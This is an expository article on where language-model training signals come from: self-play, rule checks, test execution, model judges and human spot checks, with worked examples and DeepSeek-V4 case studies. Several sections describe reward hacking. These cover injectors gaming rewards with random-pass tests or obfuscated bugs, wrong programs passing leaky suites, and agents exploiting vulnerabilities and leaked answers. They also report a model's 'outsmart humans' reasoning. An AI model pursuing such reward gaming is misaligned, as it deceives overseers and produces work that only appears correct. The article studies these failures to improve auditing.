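# Self-play and model judges as sources of training signal, and human spot checks as their audit

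## The four sources of training signal and the human spot check

A training signal is the information that a training procedure uses to change a model's behaviour. For early chat assistants, much of it came from people, who wrote example answers or marked the better of two. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual requirement at tens of thousands of human labels. Developers have since automated much of this work. Language models write problems for themselves or for other models, and programs or models score the answers. If people inspect the results at all, they inspect a small sample, which is called a spot check. How much a spot check can reveal depends on where the scores came from and how they go wrong.

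The policy is the model being trained, and the reward is the number it is trained to increase. Training signal commonly comes from four sources. In self-play, a model produces its own tasks, opponents or comparison answers and learns from the outcomes. A rule-based check is a fixed program that tests format, exact match or another stated condition. An execution result is the outcome of running code, such as which tests pass. A model judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs. Self-play supplies tasks and answers but doesn't score them, so one of the other three sources has to provide the score.

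### From a score to a changed model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and so to every possible answer. Training on a reward shifts those probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a way of doing this that compares answers to the same question with one another, group relative policy optimization. The policy writes a group of answers, each answer receives a reward, and a short calculation turns the reward into an "advantage":

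advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. The full method also limits the size of each step and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. An older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected result. Here the group average serves as that estimate.

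DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers to train its reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). If 4 answers in a group earn a reward of 1 and 12 earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each rewarded answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes no training signal.

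The calculation depends only on the rewards, not on how they were produced, so a wrong answer with a reward of 1 gets the same advantage as a right answer with the same reward in the same group. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses this property to compute separate advantages for several reward signals from one group of answers.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed a method that needs no numerical scores, only pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Training lowers this quantity:

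loss = −log σ( β × [gain of the chosen answer − gain of the rejected answer] )

An answer's gain is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under a frozen reference copy. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the policy near the copy. The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and a pair counts for more when the policy currently ranks its answers in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues started from human preferences, but the formula works the same when a program or a model chooses the better answer.

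### Self-play, from board games to language

Self-play is much older than language models. *SPADE* (2026) includes TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from 1995, in its history of self-play. Work on self-play for language models usually follows the example of AlphaZero. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started a neural network from random play, gave it the rules but no human games, and had it play both sides. Each game's final position was scored under the rules: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Updates then moved the network towards predicting that score and towards the moves its search had favoured. Within 24 hours AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go, and it lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion program.

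In games, the rules generated an endless supply of positions and determined the winner without error and with little computation. Language tasks usually lack both advantages. People write most of the prompts, as *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) points out, so the number and difficulty of their questions limit what a model can learn. There are also no fixed rules for deciding which of two essays is better.

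Some systems deal with the shortage of tasks by having a proposer set problems and a solver attempt them. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these systems in one scheme, in which the solver earns reward for right answers and the proposer for problems of suitable difficulty. In one of them, R-Zero, the proposer's reward is 1 − 2 × |p − ½|, minus a penalty for repeated questions, where p is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. Before the penalty, the reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds. A group of answers also yields no advantages when all of them succeed or all of them fail.

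Self-play systems still need a way to judge each attempt. Absolute Zero, another of these systems, does this by running code. R-Zero treats the solver's most frequent answer as correct. A fixed program does the matching, but the answer key comes from the model, so a mistake that the model makes most of the time becomes the key. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* and found it concentrated in domains where answers can be verified, such as code and mathematics. *SCOPE* (2026) and *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) try to go beyond these domains with rubrics, which are lists of criteria against which a judge scores an output one by one.

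Even in verifiable domains, self-play on language often levels off or gets worse after early gains. Yu, Liang and colleagues attribute this to models reinforcing their own biases and to a shrinking variety of problems. To counter this, they mixed in some human-labelled examples. With 5% of a 232,000-example dataset, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 across nine benchmarks, against 53.7 for R-Zero. The gain is modest, and it comes from people contributing to training rather than checking it.

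### Rules, tests and judges

*DeepSeek-R1* gives an example of rule-based scoring. For mathematics problems, the policy had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and an accuracy rule compared it with the known answer. A format rule checked whether the policy had put its reasoning between prescribed tags. The reward was the sum of the two scores, weighted equally. For programming problems, DeepSeek scored the code using a compiler and predefined test cases.

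DeepSeek did not use neural reward models, which are similar to model judges, in this part of the training. Its developers had found reward models vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without getting better at what the reward is meant to measure. They still used these models for general questions, to capture human preferences that no simple rule expresses. Model judges also score answers to such questions, and they are often reference-free, meaning they aren't shown a correct answer.

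Training on a model's own judgments goes back to two papers. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model judge which of two answers to a harmful prompt better followed a written principle, then trained a preference model on those comparisons to supply the reward. The training still used human labels for helpfulness, but none for harm.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) went further by making the policy its own judge. Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them from 0 to 5, then was trained by direct preference optimization to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. Over two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.94% to 20.44%. Its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve.

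### One coding task under each signal

Suppose the task is to write a Python function `second_largest(numbers)` that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list. The policy answers with `return sorted(numbers)[-2]`, which sorts the list and takes the second-to-last item. This correctly returns 6 for [4, 9, 6], but it returns 8 for [8, 8, 5], where the right answer is 5.

A format rule might test only whether the answer contains a function with the required name. It tests this reliably, and this answer passes because it contains such a function.

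A test suite runs the function. If the suite has three tests and none contains a repeated number, the faulty program passes and earns the full reward. Three is realistic, since MBPP, a public set of short Python problems, averages 3.1 tests per task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on MBPP and compared the results with training on an extended suite that averages 105.4. One test with [8, 8, 5] would expose the fault. Without it, the same wrong program passes on every attempt, which Zhang calls "a standing reward for a specific wrong program". This is worse than random error in the scores, which tends to average out over a long run.

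A judge reads the code without running it. It may notice the word "distinct" in the task and reject the answer, or it may accept a short and tidy line that looks right. Judges also respond to features unrelated to correctness, such as length. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used Qwen3-1.7B as both policy and judge on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The judge accepted 44.5% of the programs that failed the unit tests. The model is tiny by current standards, so the figure is a poor guide to what a frontier judge would do. But Zhou attributes the problem to the judge scoring how plausible a program looks instead of executing it, and that cause doesn't depend on size in the same way.

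A person can try [8, 8, 5] by hand and notice that none of the three tests contains a repeated number, which is a fault in the task rather than the answer. People also overlook things, and they are slow. At five minutes a program, a reviewer can check about a hundred in a working day. DeepSeek's training run for R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model, took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or more than five million answers.

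Self-play can also produce incorrect tests. If the proposer writes both the task and the reference solution, and the solution contains the same faulty line, the expected output for [8, 8, 5] becomes 8, and the test suite rejects correct programs.

### True positives, false positives and the judge–truth gap

Two rates describe the errors of any of these checks. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the check accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The judge–truth gap is the share of outputs the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers, of which 40 are correct:

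| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The true-positive rate is 36 ÷ 40, or 0.90, and the false-positive rate is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.50. The judge accepts 66% of answers when 40% are correct, a gap of 26 percentage points. Zhou expresses the gap as the share of wrong answers times the false-positive rate (0.60 × 0.50), minus the share of correct answers times the rate at which the judge rejects them (0.40 × 0.10). The gap therefore can never exceed the share of wrong answers, here 60 points, so a judge can only slightly overstate the accuracy of a policy that is nearly always right.

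A poor judge can still produce a small gap. If this judge had accepted 20 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, the gap would be zero, but half of the accepted answers would be wrong.

In group-relative training, the important quantity is the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong answers by this difference divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. For the judge in the table, this is 0.40 ÷ 0.47, or about 0.84, compared with about 2.04 for a perfect judge. Training still favours correct answers, but only about two fifths as strongly. If the two rates are equal, the policy drifts, and if the false-positive rate is higher, training favours wrong answers. The derivation uses average rates, which can look good despite Zhang's persistent errors, where the same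 wrong program passes every time on a particular task.

### Three uses of a spot check

People can check a sample of the tasks, the scores or the trained model. They check the tasks before training, to see whether the wording is clear, the reference answer is right and the tests are thorough. A fault missed at this stage affects every answer to that task. Programs can help choose which tasks to check. Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and flagged the solutions that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Tasks with more flagged solutions tended to give more false reward later, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

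A reviewer checks the scores by taking a sample of scored outputs and judging them afresh. The sample has to include rejected outputs, because reading only the accepted ones in the table would show that 30 of 66 are wrong but would not give either of the two rates. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates both rates from a small calibration set, balanced between correct and wrong answers, and adjusts the rewards to match. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) compared a self-rewarding judge with human preferences over four rounds of training and found agreement of 63.0%, 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5%. These figures show no upward trend, although Yuan and colleagues had reported that their judge improved as training went on.

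Checking scores sometimes also reveals faults in the stricter standard. In one of Zhang's model families, 2,821 rewarded answers had passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. An audit under human-adjudicated rules confirmed only 47.57% of them as wrong (weighted by record, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%). So about half of the apparent false positives may be due more to the extended tests than to the programs.

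To check the trained model, auditors judge fresh answers from it by a standard that played no part in training. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare their finished models. Zhou's held-out test of correctness was used only for auditing and stayed out of both the judge's prompt and the training. Human examples used in training and calibration sets used to adjust the rewards can't serve as the standard, because they have already shaped the model. Sample size also matters, because fifty answers picked at random will more often than not contain no instance of a fault that affects one answer in a hundred.

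## Self-play scored by running code

Self-play systems for code determine the right answers by running programs, so one model can both write the problems and attempt them without having to supply the answers. Absolute Zero uses this method on puzzles made from short Python programs, and Self-play SWE-RL uses it on bugs in real software.

### Puzzles made from a program, an input and an output

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model as both proposer and solver. Every task comes from a triplet of a program, an input, and the program's output on that input. The proposer writes the program and the input, and a Python interpreter computes the output. The solver receives part of the triplet and must supply the rest.

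In a deduction task, the solver receives a program and an input and predicts the output. If the program is the faulty line from the `second_largest` example, `return sorted(numbers)[-2]`, and the input is [8, 8, 5], the correct prediction is 8, because that is what the interpreter returns. The scoring code compares values rather than text, so a set written in a different order still counts as equal.

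In an abduction task, the solver receives the program and the output, 8, and has to find an input that produces it, such as [8, 8, 5] or [8, 9]. The interpreter runs the program on the solver's answer and accepts any input that gives 8.

In an induction task, the solver writes the program itself. The proposer takes an existing program, writes several new inputs for it and adds a message describing what the program does. The solver receives the message and half of the input–output pairs, and its program must also reproduce the other half. The hidden pairs make it harder to earn the reward with a chain of if-statements that memorises the examples.

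The line `sorted(numbers)[-2]` was a wrong solution to "return the second-largest distinct value", but it can't be wrong as the subject of a deduction or abduction task, which asks only what the program does. Absolute Zero therefore avoids most of the trouble with incorrect reference solutions. Some remains in induction tasks, because Zhao and colleagues put no constraints on what the message claims. If the message described the line as returning the second-largest distinct value, a solver that followed it would return 5 for [8, 8, 5] and lose the reward, because the interpreter's answer is 8.

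A proposed task must pass three checks before the solver receives it. The program must run on the input without an error and return something. It must not use certain packages, such as `sys` and `shutil`, that could harm the machine's Python environment. It must also return the same output when the interpreter runs it twice, because a program with random output has no single right answer. Zhao and colleagues chose only two runs to save computation, so a program that returned heads or tails at random would still pass half the time.

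The researchers started the loop with only one example, a function that returns its input unchanged. The untrained model generated a first stock of valid triplets from that example. During training, the proposer receives a few past triplets with an instruction to write something different.

### Rewarding the proposer for difficulty

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer needs a different kind of reward, because a valid task may still be useless for training. The solver therefore attempts each task several times, and the share of attempts that succeed, s, determines what the proposer earns:

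proposer reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

Suppose the solver attempts a task eight times. If every attempt fails, the proposer's reward is 0. One success gives a success rate of 1/8 and a reward of 0.875, the highest possible in this example. Four successes give a reward of 0.5, and eight give 0. A proposal that fails the validity checks counts as badly formatted and receives −1.

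The proposer and solver roles both update the same model. Absolute Zero computes advantages by comparing each reward with the average for its own role and task type, so the two roles and three task types require six separate averages.

Training the proposer made a small difference in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its prompt, the average benchmark score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full system. Removing the past examples from the proposer's prompt lowered the score to 43.8, and training on deduction tasks alone gave 43.3. A varied supply of tasks seems to have mattered more than the reward for difficulty.

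### What the puzzles taught

The main result comes from the coding version of the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder. Its overall score is the average of a coding result from three benchmarks and a mathematics result from six. The table compares this model with models that other groups trained on human-collected problems, and with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's general-purpose assistant of the same size.

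| Model | Curated training problems | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |

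Absolute Zero scores 1.8 points higher overall than Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier model in the comparison. It leads in coding by only 0.3 points, and several models trained on human-written mathematics problems still do better at mathematics. Its 15.2-point gain in mathematics is more surprising, because it trained only on tasks about code. Models trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics.

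Some of that gain may be catching up, since the coding model started far behind Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in mathematics and finished about two points ahead of it. Some of the benchmarks are also very small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 6.7% to 20.0% means the model solved four more.

Larger models gained more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B, an older model from Meta, improved by 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from a method that used curated problems.

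Zhao and colleagues also report several instances of safety-concerning reasoning in the Llama run. In one, which they call an "uh-oh moment", the model wrote that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few such passages from a small model are weak evidence that it had any such goal. But the reward depended on the format and the final answer, so the training included no check on what the reasoning said. The researchers conclude that self-play of this kind still needs human oversight, even though it needs no human-written tasks.

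### Breaking and repairing real software

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-play needs material from outside the model. It gives the thought experiment of a person who can work only with a Python interpreter, and who might learn every detail of the language but not what real codebases contain. The paper's system, built largely at Meta, therefore starts from real software projects, each packaged with everything needed to run it but without bug reports or instructions for running the tests. One model, the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, plays both an injector that introduces a bug and a solver that repairs it. Both roles can use a command line and an editor.

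The injector explores the project, works out how to run its tests and hands in five files:

- `test_script.sh` runs the tests that the injector has selected.
- `test_files.txt` lists the files containing those tests. The system restores these files before it scores a repair, so the solver gains nothing by editing them.
- `test_parser.py` converts the output of the test run into a list of which tests passed and which failed.
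- `bug_inject.diff` is the edit that breaks the code.
- `test_weaken.diff` is an edit that deletes or loosens tests so that they no longer expose the bug.

Suppose a project contains a correct version of the earlier function, `return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]`, in which `set` removes repeated values. The injector deletes `set`, which brings back the earlier fault, so the test that uses [8, 8, 5] fails. The injector then deletes that test. The solver receives the broken project and the reverse of the test edit, which shows the missing test, and is asked to make the code pass it. The system also wipes the project's version history so that the solver can't look up the original line there.

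Before the solver receives the bug, the system checks that the five files work together. The listed test files must exist in the original project and include every file that the weakening edit touches. The parser must produce usable results. When the script runs on the original code, a minimum number of tests must pass. The bug must change a minimum number of code files and make a minimum number of those tests fail, and the weakening edit must make some of the failures disappear.

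The last check, inverse mutation testing, uses the original tests to assess the changes that make up the bug. The name comes from mutation testing, in which a program makes small random changes to code to see whether a test suite detects them. For each file in the bug, the system starts from the fully broken project, restores only that file and reruns the tests. At least one test that failed before must now pass.

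This check catches bugs padded with irrelevant changes. If the injector broke `second_largest` in one file and changed an unrelated comment in another to reach the minimum number of files, restoring the second file would fix no failing tests, and the system would reject the bug. The check also rejects some genuine bugs. If every failing test depends on two broken files at once, restoring either file alone fixes none of the tests.

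The solver earns +1 if all the specified tests pass and −1 otherwise. The injector's reward adapts the one from Absolute Zero:

injector reward = −1 if the checks fail, −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The table sets it beside the rewards in Absolute Zero and R-Zero, leaving out R-Zero's penalty for repeated questions.

| Solver's success rate | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL | R-Zero |
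|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.775 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | −0.575 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

Each value in the SWE-RL column is the Absolute Zero value multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so the two rewards rank valid tasks in the same order. The penalty of 0.8 affects how a valid bug compares with an invalid one. A valid bug that the solver never repairs earns only 0.2 more than a bug that fails the checks, which still gives the injector some credit for passing them.

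On paper, the best success rate is just above zero. In practice the system estimates it from eight attempts, and a very hard bug will often produce eight failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected Absolute Zero reward is

expected reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The second term removes the reward of 1 that the formula 1 − s would otherwise give when all eight attempts fail. At p = 0.05, all eight fail about two times in three, and the expected reward is only 0.29. The expected reward peaks at about 0.65, when p is roughly 0.26. The SWE-RL reward peaks at the same p, which Wei and colleagues put at around 0.2.

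The solver's failed repairs can become new bugs to fix. Suppose the solver answers with `list(set(numbers))[-2]`, which removes repeated values but no longer sorts the list. The system can use this broken code as the starting point for a new repair task. Wei and colleagues call the result a higher-order bug. Such bugs resemble the mistakes programmers make while trying to fix something, whereas the injector's own bugs often consist of missing code. The process stops after one step because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

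### Gains on human bug reports

Wei and colleagues tested the model on the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, which people have checked, and the 731 generally harder ones in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. During self-play, the success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks present problems as written descriptions, which the solver had never received in training.

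Those figures measure improvement over the starting model. To compare self-play with human data, the researchers also trained the same model on the same software projects with the same settings, but gave it bug descriptions, tests and test commands that people had written or curated. Self-play stayed ahead of this baseline on both benchmarks throughout training, though its lead was smaller than its total gain. The researchers put the typical standard error of a comparison on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points. The 10.4-point rise is well above that, but a narrow lead at any one moment could be due to chance.

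The injector's prompt affected the results. When simply prompted for bugs, the injector made superficial one-line edits, such as changing `var = 0` to `var = 1` or deleting `set` in the example above. Such edits could pass every consistency check and still be of little use for training the solver. Results improved when the injector was instructed to remove substantial pieces of code, and improved again when it also reintroduced old bugs by undoing fixes from the project's history.

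The reward for difficulty again made little difference when Wei and colleagues compared it with a simpler one that ignored the solver and gave +1 for any bug that passed the checks. They suspect that the injector can't learn enough about what makes a bug suitable from a single noisy success rate. Keeping the bugs up to date did help. A solver trained only on bugs from earlier runs did worse than one whose injector kept learning alongside it, and training the injector alone made the model worse at repairs.

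### How an injector could win without teaching anything

An injector can increase its reward in ways that leave the solver with nothing to learn, whereas a chess player improves its results by playing better chess. Wei and colleagues describe several of these strategies in an appendix, as theoretical possibilities rather than behaviour they observed.

The simplest is a test that passes at random. If it passes about a quarter of the time, the injector gets close to its best expected reward, whatever the solver does. Checking for consistent results by running the same code twice, as Absolute Zero does, wouldn't solve the problem, because the test could calculate its "random" number from the text of the submitted code. Each repair would then get the same result every time, but different repairs could get different results.

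Protecting the tests doesn't fully solve the problem either. The injector could place the random failure inside the program and scramble the rest of the code so that the solver couldn't find it. The solver's best response would then be to change nothing. Wei and colleagues doubt that any rule can exclude this in principle as long as the injector can write arbitrary programs.

Another strategy needs much less freedom and would also work in Absolute Zero. A proposer could set only long multiplication problems and add digits whenever the solver improved. Every answer would be correct and every task would have the desired difficulty, but the solver would learn only multiplication. Chaining several moderately hard problems into one would have a similar effect.

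The researchers therefore advise against letting this kind of self-play run to its optimum, which is the opposite of the lesson from AlphaZero. They recommend drawing tasks from large and varied collections of real code and keeping the injector close to its original instructions. Both measures limit how far the injector can exploit the reward, but they also limit how far the model can develop independently of human material, which was part of the appeal of self-play.

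### What a passing test leaves open

Running a program shows whether it gives a particular output, provided that the result doesn't vary between runs, but not whether the test expresses what anyone meant. In Self-play SWE-RL, the listed test files must already exist in the project, and the original code serves as the standard. The system uses no human labels for its bugs, but it depends on the judgement of the developers who wrote those tests. If the original function has a fault that no test covers, a repair that reproduces the fault earns the full reward. Tests can also be wrong or too narrow, which is why people had to check the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

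The solver also receives the tests it has to pass, so it could learn to satisfy them without repairing the underlying behaviour. Wei and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they suggest keeping some tests private in future. They also tried to have the model write ordinary bug reports for its own bugs, but gave up because the reports copied the test edits, contradicted themselves or converged on one pattern. Running the tests could show whether a repair worked, but not how well a report described the problem.

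Running code also doesn't show whether a task was worth learning. In *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model made four attempts at each of 63 valid, self-generated bugs. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on 3. Those 50 bugs, 79% of the total, produced no training signal, even though the tests had scored every attempt.

SWE-growth adds a teacher, a second model that stays frozen while the first, the student, trains. The teacher succeeded at least once in four tries on 17 of the 47 bugs where every attempt had failed. When the teacher repairs a bug at least twice, the student first learns to imitate the successful repairs. The student then practises by reinforcement learning on bugs it sometimes repairs but the teacher repairs more often. The injector earns a reward for bugs that are useful in either step.

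Starting from 101 real issues, the student's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 31.7%. Liang and colleagues also built their own version of Self-play SWE-RL, which reached 29.1% from the same starting model, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points between evaluations. Wei and colleagues had reported a much larger gain, but with a different model and implementation. Plain imitation of a teacher on more than 6,500 examples reached 30.8%, so access to a stronger model probably accounts for much of the improvement, though it may not account for all of it. In a separate experiment, a teacher that solved slightly fewer benchmark problems than the student still helped it, because the two could solve different problems.

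### When the model's own vote replaces the interpreter

Most questions can't be answered by running code, so R-Zero uses the solver's most common answer as the answer key. Suppose the right answer is 15, but five of the solver's eight attempts give 12 and three give 15. The key is then 12, and the five wrong answers each receive a reward of 1. Group-relative training gives each wrong answer an advantage of about +0.77 and each right answer about −1.29. The update makes the right answer less likely, and 12 becomes more likely to win the next vote.

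The apparent success rate of 5/8 also earns the proposer a high reward, 0.75 before any penalty for repetition. The proposer's reward is highest when the answers split evenly, which is when the majority answer is the weakest evidence of the truth. Absolute Zero also rewards its proposer for hard tasks, but a task's difficulty doesn't affect whether the interpreter gets the answer right.

The questions can also deteriorate. Yu, Liang and colleagues added a little human data to R-Zero and tracked its questions during training. A score for the variety of word pairs in the questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. The score later recovered, but by then the questions were far longer, and longer texts contain more different word pairs whatever their subject. The questions also became harder, which the researchers attribute mainly to their length. This looks much like the narrow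 strategy Wei and colleagues describe, with extra words in place of extra digits.

In the guided version, called R-Few, the proposer receives between zero and five human examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on both human and generated questions, but only those it answers correctly between 30% and 70% of the time, and the human examples carry extra weight. With these changes, question length and variety stayed stable. With 1% of the human dataset, or about 2,300 examples, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.1, against 56.0 for a model trained on the full set. A 4-billion-parameter model fell further short of the full-data result, reaching 50.7 even with 5% of the data, against 54.3 with the full set.

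Scoring answers with an interpreter didn't guarantee a better result on these benchmarks, which cover mathematics and general knowledge. Absolute Zero averaged 52.8 with the larger model, slightly below R-Zero, although Yu, Liang and colleagues took that figure from another paper and did not run the system themselves. Exact scoring on code puzzles may help less here than rougher scoring on a wider range of questions. SPICE, which draws both its questions and its answers from documents, scored 55.4, higher than both.

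Human examples also widened the range of questions in an experiment by Yu, Mou and colleagues. They asked several current models to write 1,000 questions each and estimated how many distinct kinds of question each set contained. Without examples, the most varied set scored 12.0. Using 175 instructions from an existing collection as a guide raised the score to as high as 29.1, depending on how the prompt used them. But more varied questions don't make the majority's answers more accurate.

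The same researchers show that gains from repeated training on such answers can level off. Over three rounds of training on its own selected answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model improved from 37.1 to 40.3, and a 7-billion-parameter model from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds brought marginal gains or losses. Yu, Mou and colleagues suggest that label errors had accumulated. Such errors can't be the only reason self-play levels off, because SWE-growth also reached a plateau even though tests scored every repair. Its best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 32.0% when it started from 101 real issues and 33.3% when it started from 1,000.

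## Several signals in one pipeline, with the DeepSeek-V4 models as the case

Developers usually want one model that can write both programs and business letters. An interpreter can score the programs but not the letters, so developers need several kinds of score and a way to combine them. DeepSeek describes its approach in two reports. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two open models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) covers a model that followed in September 2026.

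### Separate specialists, merged into one model

For V4, DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent work (using tools over many steps). It trained each specialist to imitate good examples from its domain, then applied group relative policy optimization with prompts and rewards chosen for that domain.

As with R1, DeepSeek used rules and test cases to score answers that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaced the usual reward model, which is trained on many human judgments, with a judge that follows a rubric. The policy itself acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering together. DeepSeek claims robust scoring from only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but its account of the method gives no error rates for the judge or comparison with a conventional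 reward model. A policy that judges its own answers may also accept its own mistakes, much as R-Zero's majority votes did.

The Kimi Team (2025) had Kimi K2, an earlier Chinese model, judge its own answers to open-ended prompts by comparing them against rubrics. During training, the team also kept updating the judge on answers to tasks whose results programs could verify. These updates help the judge keep up with a changing policy, although skill at judging mathematics may not carry over to judging essays.

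DeepSeek combined its specialists in a last stage, on-policy distillation. A student model writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next word towards those of the specialists, which act as teachers. The procedure lowers this quantity:

loss = w₁ × D(student, teacher 1) + w₂ × D(student, teacher 2) + …

D measures how far the student's probabilities are from a teacher's, and each teacher's weight w reflects its importance. V4 had more than 10 teachers, and V4.1-Flash had more than 40.

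V4's predecessor used reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks at this stage. With distillation, DeepSeek doesn't have to decide how many rubric points are worth one passed test. But the distillation formula contains no test results or rubric scores, so if a specialist has learned to exploit a faulty reward, nothing in this stage stops the student from copying that behavior.

### How agents build a coding task

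For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek put most of its post-training effort into supplying tasks. It treats a task as a problem, an environment to work in and a system for verifying the result. It also trains the model to construct tasks, rewarding both difficulty and correctness. A task counts as correct if these three parts have no critical flaws. The model's role in constructing tasks resembles the proposer's in self-play.

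The coding tasks come from two places. Employees and outside partners supply records of their sessions with coding agents, from which DeepSeek keeps the very complex ones and those where the model did badly, and then removes duplicates. The other source is public software projects on GitHub with enough stars, the site's measure of popularity. Several agents then turn this material into tasks:

1. A planning agent checks that the project runs in a container, an isolated software environment, and that a program can verify the work. It chooses a starting point, designs several possible changes and lists what the tests should check.
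2. A building agent installs the necessary software, writes the test code and the task description, tries everything out and removes any traces of the solution.
3. Several different agents attempt the task.
4. An inspection agent reads the task together with those attempts. It looks for broken environments, factual errors, tests that don't match the description and opportunities for reward hacking.
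5. If the task fails inspection, a repair agent corrects it and adjusts any tests that are too easy or too hard. The task then goes back for verification.

There are two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the starting code and should pass once the work is done, while pass-to-pass tests check that the agent hasn't broken anything that already worked. If the starting code is the faulty `return sorted(numbers)[-2]`, a test that expects 5 for [8, 8, 5] is fail-to-pass, and one that expects 6 for [4, 9, 6] is pass-to-pass.

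Suppose the building agent leaves the word "distinct" out of the description. A solver could reasonably return 8 for [8, 8, 5] and fail the test. If several solvers do this, the inspection agent has good reason to suspect the description. Self-play SWE-RL's consistency checks only run code, so they couldn't find a mismatch between a test and a written description. An inspection agent can find such a mismatch but may miss it.

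DeepSeek also builds tasks for general office work. It writes imitations of business software, with the same inputs, outputs and restrictions as the real tools, based on interactions that employees and partners choose to share. Employees also report cases where the model failed, and the pipeline recreates the conditions so the model can train on them. DeepSeek doesn't specify whether a program or a judge scores each of these tasks.

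DeepSeek keeps checking the quality of tasks after they enter training, using the new attempts from each run. These attempts could expose a fault that the first few solvers didn't trigger.

The environment needs protection too. During training, DeepSeek frequently saw agents attempt reward hacking or accidentally crash their environments. Some agents exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities, and some attempts involved answers that had leaked through the services that supply software packages. Tests give good evidence of an agent's ability only if the agent can't find the answer elsewhere. DeepSeek restricted the agents' permissions and network access, and it counts a crash as a failed attempt.

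The table brings together the scores in the two reports.

| What receives a score | Source of the score | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are easy to verify | Rules or test cases | V4 |
| Open-ended answers | The policy as judge, with a rubric | V4 |
| Work on a coding project | Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests | V4.1-Flash |
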